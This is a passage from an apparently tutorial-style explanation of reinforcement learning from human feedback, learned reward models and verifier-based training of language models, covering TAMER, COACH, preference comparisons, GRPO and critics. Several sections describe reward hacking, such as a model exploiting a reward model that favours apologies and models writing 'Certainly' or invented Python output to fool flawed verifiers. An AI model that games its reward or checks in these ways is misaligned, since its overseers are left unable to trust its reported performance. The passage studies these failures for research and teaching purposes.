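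Transitive RL applies only to goal-reaching tasks and assumes that nothing is random. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) shows what goes wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to A or B with equal probability, and the goal is one step from A but ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the true value is ½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938. The recordings include a two-step route through A, so divide and conquer estimates the value as 0.99² = 0.980, as if the agent could choose where the teleporter sends it. More data doesn't correct this. Transitive RL also never learns a value for a state and a goal that don't occur in the same recording.

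GTRL brings back the one-step target, which averages over the places the teleporter can lead to and needs no state in between. When a state and goal appear in the same recording, GTRL uses the larger of the one-step target and the product. Otherwise, it uses the one-step target alone. It also gives less weight to goals that the agent reached by luck. The average success rate rose from 32.5% to 42.2% on four tasks with random teleporters, and from 9.8% to 35.2% on five tasks where the agent had to combine pieces of different recordings. On ten standard tasks without randomness, it rose from 55.2% to 72.7%. For states and goals that no recording connects, GTRL still has to pass values back one step at a time.

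## How does learned or human-given reward differ from an observed score?

Every method so far relies on the environment to give a reward after each action, but most tasks outside games have no score. Instead, a person can supply the reward by approving or disapproving of what the agent does, or designers can train a network to predict what a person would approve of. Neither kind of reward means the same thing as a change in score, and an agent that treats them as equivalent can learn the wrong behaviour.

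### Praise and blame from a trainer

In TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a key. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based the method on the idea that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects. Someone who knows chess would praise the queen sacrifice from the first section as soon as the player made it, although the game gives no reward until checkmate. The praise is therefore more like an action value than a reward.

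For this reason TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted feedback from the trainer, without adding up future feedback. The prediction comes from a model, Ĥ(s,a), trained by ordinary supervised learning. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0, which makes the action value equal to the reward. The training target is the trainer's feedback alone, with no bootstrapping, because the trainer has already considered the action's later effects. A Q-learner that treated the praise as a reward would count the benefit of the sacrifice twice, once in the praise and again in the value of the next position.

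Human feedback also has gaps and delays that a game score doesn't. TAMER learns nothing from a step without feedback, since the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied. People take a fraction of a second to react, so when decisions come quickly, TAMER divides each signal among the last few actions.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, investigated what happens when an agent adds up future feedback. They first looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive the mountain car out of its valley. Over the whole session, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive feedback even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

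This habit is harmless when γ is 0, but not when γ is high. Suppose the feedback averages 0.5 per step while the agent walks in a circle. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Every route to the goal may be worth less, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the feedback. Knox and Stone trained agents at various discount factors to maximize the feedback predicted by models of 19 mountain car trainers. At γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the task allows, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. One remedy was to send the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, instead of ending the task, so that it could earn more feedback. In a small grid world, agents then learned well at every discount factor tested below 1.

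### Feedback that depends on the learner

A game gives the same points for the same move however well the player has been doing. Knox and Stone suspected that people don't, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to 50 (greatest reward).

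The researchers had scripted all the dog's moves. In the first two episodes, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others saw an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long way round, and the rest saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the long way round. These are the average responses to its first step:

| Dog's behaviour in earlier episodes | Feedback for the same step |
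| --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

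The experiment shows clearly that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it supports the advantage formula less well. A dog that takes the long way round for the third time is doing what it always does, so the advantage of that step is zero. Participants gave the step −18.3 on average, perhaps to punish the dog for failing to improve.

If feedback is an advantage, it can replace the critic in a policy-gradient method. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, updates the policy's weights θ with

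θ ← θ + αf∇log π(a|s)

where f is the person's feedback. An actor-critic method would normally use the critic's TD error there. With COACH, one of the researchers taught a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

TAMER failed at two of the five, and a simpler test showed how it can unlearn a behaviour. The trainer first gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, which added up to a large total. A single reward of 1 later on was less than that total, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying still, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

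### Learning a reward from comparisons

DQN needed 38 days of play for each game, which is more than a person could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model on those judgements. The model then supplied a reward for every step, although people had seen less than 1% of the steps.

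Three processes run at the same time. The agent plays and learns to maximize the predicted reward. The program picks pairs of short clips from its play, one or two seconds long, and asks a person which clip is better. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its new predictions go to the agent. The person can also call the clips equal or say that they can't be compared, and the program discards pairs that can't be compared. People took three to five seconds to answer. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

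The reward model gives a number r̂ for each step, but the label covers a whole pair of clips. To connect the two, let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards in each clip. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, P = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between predictions and answers,

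L = −Σ [ μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P) ]

where μ₁ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, μ₂ is the reverse, and both are ½ for a tie. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose the second.

The gradient of this loss with respect to each step's reward in the first clip is P − μ₁. If the person chooses the first clip, training pushes every reward in it up with a strength of 0.27 and every reward in the second clip down with the same strength. One answer doesn't show which moment made the first clip better. The model can learn that only from many pairs, when some kinds of moment keep appearing in the preferred clips.

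People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which changes the prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05, or 71% in the example.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose we add a constant c to the predicted reward of every step. For two clips of 25 steps, both sums rise by 25c, and

exp(R₁ + 25c) / (exp(R₁ + 25c) + exp(R₂ + 25c)) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

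because the factor exp(25c) cancels. The loss is exactly the same for every c, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't show where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues settle the question by shifting the predictions so that they average zero.

Which reward counts as zero affects the best policy when episodes vary in length, as the maze in the section on clipping showed. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, which turned each game into one continuous run. They hid them mainly because the end of an episode can reveal how well the agent is doing.

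Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. If one clip earns 10 points, the label is the same whether the other earns 11 or 100. In the formula, a larger gap between the sums means that people choose one clip more consistently, which doesn't necessarily mean that it's much better.

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards they see in it. They might instead judge it by regret, which is how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available. Suppose one clip shows an agent in a hopeless position playing perfectly and scoring nothing, while another shows an agent scoring one point but missing an easy chance at five. A person judging by regret would favour the first clip, even though the second has the higher summed reward.

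*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret, the same training fits the advantage function of the optimal policy instead of a reward. That function is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others, so an agent could take the action with the highest number, as TAMER does. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to judge only what happens in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. This instruction favours judging by summed reward, but people may not follow it.

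### When human labels beat the true reward

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and the seven Atari games from the first DQN paper. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained on labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as with the true reward. In most Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on the program's labels, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

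In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels played better than one trained on the true score. The score rewards overtaking other cars, which an agent exploring at random rarely manages, so the policy-gradient method learned little from it. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, so the agent trained on their labels could start learning much earlier. It performed about as well as DQN trained on the true score.

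Similarly, human labels did much better than the program's on the four-legged Ant robot. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful step towards walking. Across the robot tasks, even 1,400 labels from the program gave slightly better results than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to assign positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high rewards, which would make the learned reward partly an estimate of value.

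These gains come from a form of reward shaping that, unlike potential-based shaping, doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The evidence is also thin, since each result with human labels comes from a single run.

### Playing Atari without the score

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest comparison with DQN. Its agent learns action values with a descendant of DQN that uses a replay memory, a target network and Double DQN's correction. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and hid the ends of games. The agent started from a human expert's recorded games, and its reward came from a model trained on comparisons of 25-step clips.

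DQN's memory stores the reward with each transition. Here a transition contains only the screen, the action, the discount factor and the next screen. Each time the agent draws a batch, the current reward model computes the rewards, so the one-step target is

y = r̂(s) + γQ(s′,a∗;w⁻)

where a∗ is the action that the current network rates highest. In DQN's target, r was an observation. In this one, both terms are predictions by networks, and only the screens and the action come from the game.

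Comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, so Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They found this standard deviation by trial and error and report that it matters for stability, as the earlier results on reward scale would suggest.

They used up to 6,800 labels per game, or about nine hours of a person's time, and also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most experiments the labels came from a program that compared the true scores of the clips, which let them run many tests. These are the average scores after 50 million steps with the full set of labels, together with extra labels that automatically ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. The last column shows a similar agent trained on the true score:

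| Game | Learned reward | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the true score worked better than training on the learned reward in seven games, although the labels used for the learned reward covered less than 1% of the agent's steps. The gap is widest in Seaquest, where the submarine has to surface for air. Running out of air carried only a small penalty, which the agent could outweigh by staying down and shooting more enemies. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting.

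Adding comparisons improved on pure imitation of the expert in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the researchers added the automatic labels. Without the expert's demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, because comparing clips can't help much when no clip shows anything worth preferring.

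Real people's labels worked better than the program's labels only in Beam Rider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalized deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. People had also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements, even though similar shaping had helped in Enduro.

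### Value error and reward error

An agent with a learned reward can be wrong in two ways. Its value estimate may not match the predicted reward that it will really collect, which is a value error. The predicted reward may also differ from what people wanted, which is a reward error. If Q is the network's estimate, Q_r̂ the return the policy would really get in predicted rewards, and Q_r its return in the intended rewards, then

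Q − Q_r = (Q − Q_r̂) + (Q_r̂ − Q_r)

The first bracket is the value error and the second is the effect of the reward error.

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 0.1 for every step the agent spends shooting at a wall. At γ = 0.99, shooting at the wall forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in predicted reward but scores nothing in the game. The network initially values shooting at the wall at 14, and correctly values another action at 6. As the agent keeps shooting, the estimate falls from 14 to 10 and the value error disappears. But 10 is still more than 6, so the agent continues to shoot at the wall, and more play won't change that. With the true score, the same experience would have brought the estimate down to zero.

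An agent usually corrects an overrated action by trying it and seeing what happens, but this works only for value errors. Correcting a reward error requires new information from outside the loop, such as a person's comparison of a clip of wall-shooting with something better.

| Source of reward | What the number expresses | What corrects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game score | Points gained in that step | It needs no correction as a record of the score |
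| Direct feedback | A person's verdict on an action, often including its later effects | The person's later feedback |
| Reward model | A prediction, fitted to comparisons of whole clips | New comparisons |

(A true score can still reward something its designer didn't intend, which is a different problem from predicting the score wrongly.)

Ibarz and colleagues showed how much the new comparisons matter. They froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though the model was already good when training began. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed, because they had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward.

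When the model kept learning alongside the agent, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips and received unfavourable labels, and the scores recovered. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same problem in Pong when they gathered labels only at the start. The reward model had learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, and some agents repeated the same volley endlessly.

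### A reward that changes during training

New labels correct the reward model, but they also change the agent's task while it is learning. Suppose new comparisons teach the model that shooting at the wall deserves 0 instead of 0.1. Since the program recomputes rewards for every batch, old transitions immediately get the corrected reward. If the memory stored rewards instead, the agent would keep learning from the outdated ones until newer transitions replaced them.

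The value estimates, however, still reflect the old reward. The estimate for shooting at the wall is 10, so the next target is 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and each full round of updates lowers the estimate by only 1%. The estimate takes 51 rounds to fall below 6, the value of the better action. Until then, the agent keeps shooting at the wall even though its reward model is now correct.

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they wanted an algorithm that could handle a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that a DQN-type learner could too. Without the expert's games, it scored 100 in Breakout and 1,600 in Enduro, compared with 20 and 0 for the policy-gradient agent on a similar number of labels from a program. The policy-gradient agent did better in Beam Rider, with 10,000 against 3,000, and in Q\*bert, with 13,000 against 5,800. The two experiments differed in other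 ways, so these scores don't show which type of algorithm handles a changing reward better.

### Optimizing a reward model too far

Reward models now matter most for language models, where an episode is usually a prompt and a response. In over-optimization, training keeps raising the predicted reward after the real quality of the responses has begun to fall. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy trained with it learned to exploit this persistently, and training collapsed.

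In best-of-N sampling, a program generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. As N grows, the quality of the chosen response can rise and then fall. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a useless apology that gets the top score, and that the reward model ranks all the others correctly. With N = 10, the responses include an apology only 1% of the time, so the program nearly always picks the best of ten real answers. With N = 1,000, it picks an apology 63% of the time, and with N = 5,000, 99% of the time. Searching more responses for the highest score makes it more likely that the program will pick one of the reward model's rare mistakes, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated actions.

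Some reward model errors are harmless even under strong optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant for every response. It ranks responses exactly as the true reward would, so selecting harder for high scores does no damage. An error is harmful when it inflates the scores of the kinds of response that optimization can find.

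To measure over-optimization without paying people to judge every response, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model instead. This model labels the comparisons that train a smaller reward model, and later grades the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to study how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Leo Gao and others had earlier found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and later stalls or declines.

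Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data say nothing about the rest. The best of 2M such draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, which limits the gain from the data. Moving the policy by K can't raise the average quality by more than σ√(2K) either. The smaller limit applies, so the possible gain grows roughly as

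√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on and can only exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest model. More data therefore helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they don't test what happens when training changes the policy.

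*Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed policies through training with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score and the training reward rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training reward rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

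A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models judging which of two stories was better. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

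The fixed set contains ordinary stories, while a judge used in training has to rate whatever the policy has learned to write. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge of the same kind. In another test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

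Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Raychev and colleagues caution that the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges that reasoned and those that answered at once also had different training. The gold model also answers at once, so it may share the preferences of the judges that did best. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from policies trained with judges that answered at once in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Stories with high gold ratings could still be repetitive. In one highly rated setting, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

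Collecting new labels as the policy changes, which worked in Atari, also helps language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training a reward model and then a policy, with a gold model providing the labels instead of people. Over-optimization shrank over the rounds as the reward models matched the gold model more closely. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained.

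## How are value estimates used when language models train on checkable answers?

Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can check the result. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or run generated code on a set of tests. Researchers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the checking program a verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and note that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

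### A value is a chance of success

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Every reward is zero until the answer is complete, when the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The discount factor is usually 1, so the return is this final reward. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the verifier will accept the model's finished answer.

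Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are deterministic. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, write the consequences as

Q(s,a) = V(s·a)

A(s,a) = V(s·a) − V(s)

where s·a is the text s with a added to the end. Each action leads to a known text, so a critic for state values is enough to compare actions. If the chance of success is 0.4 before a step and 0.6 after it, the step has an advantage of 0.2. The same formulas hold if a is a whole paragraph instead of a single token.

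### How a verifier differs from a game score

Like a game's score, a verifier's verdict comes from a program. The score can't be wrong about how many points the player has, but a verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

Gupta and Joshi found that whether a verifier more often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, for example when the key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. Acceptance also depends heavily on settings, as four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct but rewritten answers.

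Unit tests often accept wrong programs because they cover only some inputs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were really wrong. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too much. One produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a standard set of maths problems, and some judges have approved a response that was just a colon.

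### The group average as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods traditionally subtract a critic's estimate from the reward as a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

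If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the baseline is 0.25. The correct answers get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the wrong ones get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so division turns these into 1.73 and −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct answers | Baseline | Advantage if right / wrong | After division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
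| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives relatively more weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

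When all eight answers get the same reward, the group gives no information about which answer to prefer (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the model. This happens often. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 66% of groups, and if it solves the problem 90% of the time, all eight will be right in 43%. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters these groups out.

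Subtracting a baseline b doesn't bias the policy update, provided b doesn't depend on the answer being updated. Averaged over all the answers y that the model might write, the baseline contributes

b Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. This is why a bad baseline only adds noise. GRPO breaks the condition slightly, since each answer's own reward is part of the group average. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, show that this is harmless before the division. With K answers, the advantage is just (K − 1)/K times what it would be if the baseline averaged only the other answers. In the example, the other seven answers average 1/7 for a correct answer, which gives an advantage of 6/7, and 7/8 of that is 0.75.

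### What verifier errors do to training

If a verifier makes its errors at random, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one gets the false-positive rate. The gap between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If a checker gives 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, right answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. Subtracting the group baseline removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, which leaves the useful signal at 70% of the size it would have with an error-free checker. In theory, learning slows when J is positive, stops when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code matched these predictions, though false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

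Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP. With probability p, they reversed every test result in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage. On average this multiplies the advantages by 1 − 2p, or 0.6 when p is 20%. Late in training, scores were within one percentage point of the error-free score of 0.890 for p up to 20%, two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

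Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while errors that affected whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. The GRPO table may explain why. If all eight answers are right and the verifier wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, but if it rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the errors do no harm.

Real verifiers have consistent blind spots, which a model can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such blind spots into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic properly. Once the verifier accepted nearly every answer, the answers within a group no longer differed in reward, which left the model nothing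 to learn from, and accuracy levelled off too low. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how training turned out. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the training results were worse. False negatives were much less harmful. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, as one model switched to Chinese. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step.

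Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues for studying the errors already present in real test suites. These errors can have milder effects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, gaps in the MBPP tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on other problems.

A rising test score isn't good evidence that the verifier works. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, though some suggest the model had already seen the benchmark. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

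### One verdict for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a proof is sound until a slip in the last line, training makes the sound steps less likely too. A critic can distinguish between them, and how it does so depends on λ, the setting that mixes observed and estimated returns. With no discounting, the two extremes are

λ = 1: A = R − V(s)

λ = 0: A = V(s·a) − V(s)

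where R is the verifier's verdict. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0 its estimates replace the verdict for every step except the last.

Consider an answer in four parts that ends up wrong. The chance of success is 0.25 at the start, and a perfect critic follows it from there:

| Part of the answer | Value afterwards | GRPO, undivided | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
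| Sets up the problem well | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Finds a good method | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Makes a mistake | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Writes the wrong result | 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Only λ = 0 rewards the two good parts. At λ = 1 the good method is penalized more than under GRPO, because the answer failed from a promising position. But 60% of the answers that continue from the good method succeed, so its average advantage at λ = 1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as at λ = 0. The λ = 1 estimate is therefore correct on average, but it takes many answers to get close to that average.

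The λ = 0 estimate depends entirely on the critic. If the critic puts the value after the mistake at 0.7 instead of 0.1, the mistake gets +0.1 and the last part gets −0.7. At λ = 1, the mistake still gets −0.6. GRPO is a λ = 1 method whose baseline estimates the value at the prompt, so it has no critic whose errors could affect it.

### Why critics fell out of use

Early methods for training language models on human preferences used PPO with a critic. The critic took a lot of memory and compute because, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it was usually another network as large as the language model. It was also hard to train, and GRPO performed about as well without one.

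The standard settings made critics look worse than necessary. PPO for language models typically used λ of about 0.95. In a 1,000-token answer, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is roughly λ to the power of 1,000, which is less than 10⁻²². Training on the first tokens therefore depended almost entirely on the critic's estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-R1 report, which popularized training without a critic, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. In their test on reasoning puzzles, λ = 0.999888 did significantly better than λ = 1. At that setting, the final reward still has a weight of 40% in the first token's advantage for an 8,192-token answer.

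In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes of instability by training a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100%. After they changed PPO's rule for limiting the size of updates, training was stable at λ = 1 but failed at λ = 0.99.

One cause was that the critic predicted values below 0 or above 1, even though it was estimating a probability. Another was that the critic's training target included its own earlier estimates. The critic soon appeared to explain nearly all the variation in its target, but the policy's training remained unstable.

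As a remedy, Qi and colleagues restricted the critic's output to the range from 0 to 1 and trained it only on the verifier's final result. The policy can still use a λ slightly below 1, which they adjust to the length of each answer. Given the same total number of answers, their method with one answer per prompt matched or beat a GRPO variant with 16. The comparison doesn't count the extra computation for the critic.

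### What groups cost

All the answers in a group must finish before training can use any of them, so one very long answer delays the rest. The delay is worst for agents that take many steps with tools. To avoid it, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the group with one attempt per prompt and a critic.

Groups also reduce the variety of prompts in a batch. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that with N answers in a batch and m answers per prompt, the variance of the update is

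(W + mP)/N

where W is the variation between answers to the same prompt and P is the variation between prompts. If W and P are equal, going from one answer per prompt to eight raises the variance from 2/N to 9/N. This assumes that the baseline is equally good in both cases, which without groups requires some other way to estimate it.

Training with a poor critic can be worse than training without one. *EVPO* (2026) measures a critic by its explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than a constant. The sign of the explained variance reliably predicted whether the critic helped or hurt. Critics are least reliable at the start of training, and *Li²SAO* (2026) treats this early unreliability as the main problem for methods without groups.

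Venkatraman and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, a baseline called TETHER, starts as the average score of the other answers in the group and shifts towards the critic's predictions as they improve. It beat a plain critic on all four tasks they tried, but on Sudoku it still did worse than the group average.

Their other remedy is to give the critic information the policy doesn't have, such as the solved Sudoku grid. The critic can then compare the partial grid with the solution instead of solving the puzzle. This did better than both the plain critic and the group average on every task. It doesn't bias the policy at λ = 1, because the solution doesn't depend on which token the policy writes next. The critic must not receive the rest of the answer, though, because that does depend on the token.

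### A critic that reasons first

An ordinary critic estimates whether a half-written answer will succeed in a single pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too little computation, since the judgment can take many steps of reasoning. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, with ten training runs at each size. The largest critics were about as inaccurate as the smallest, and results varied a lot between runs.

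Their method, GenAC, uses a language model as the critic. It reasons in words about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get a value v. Its own reward is

1 − (R − v)²

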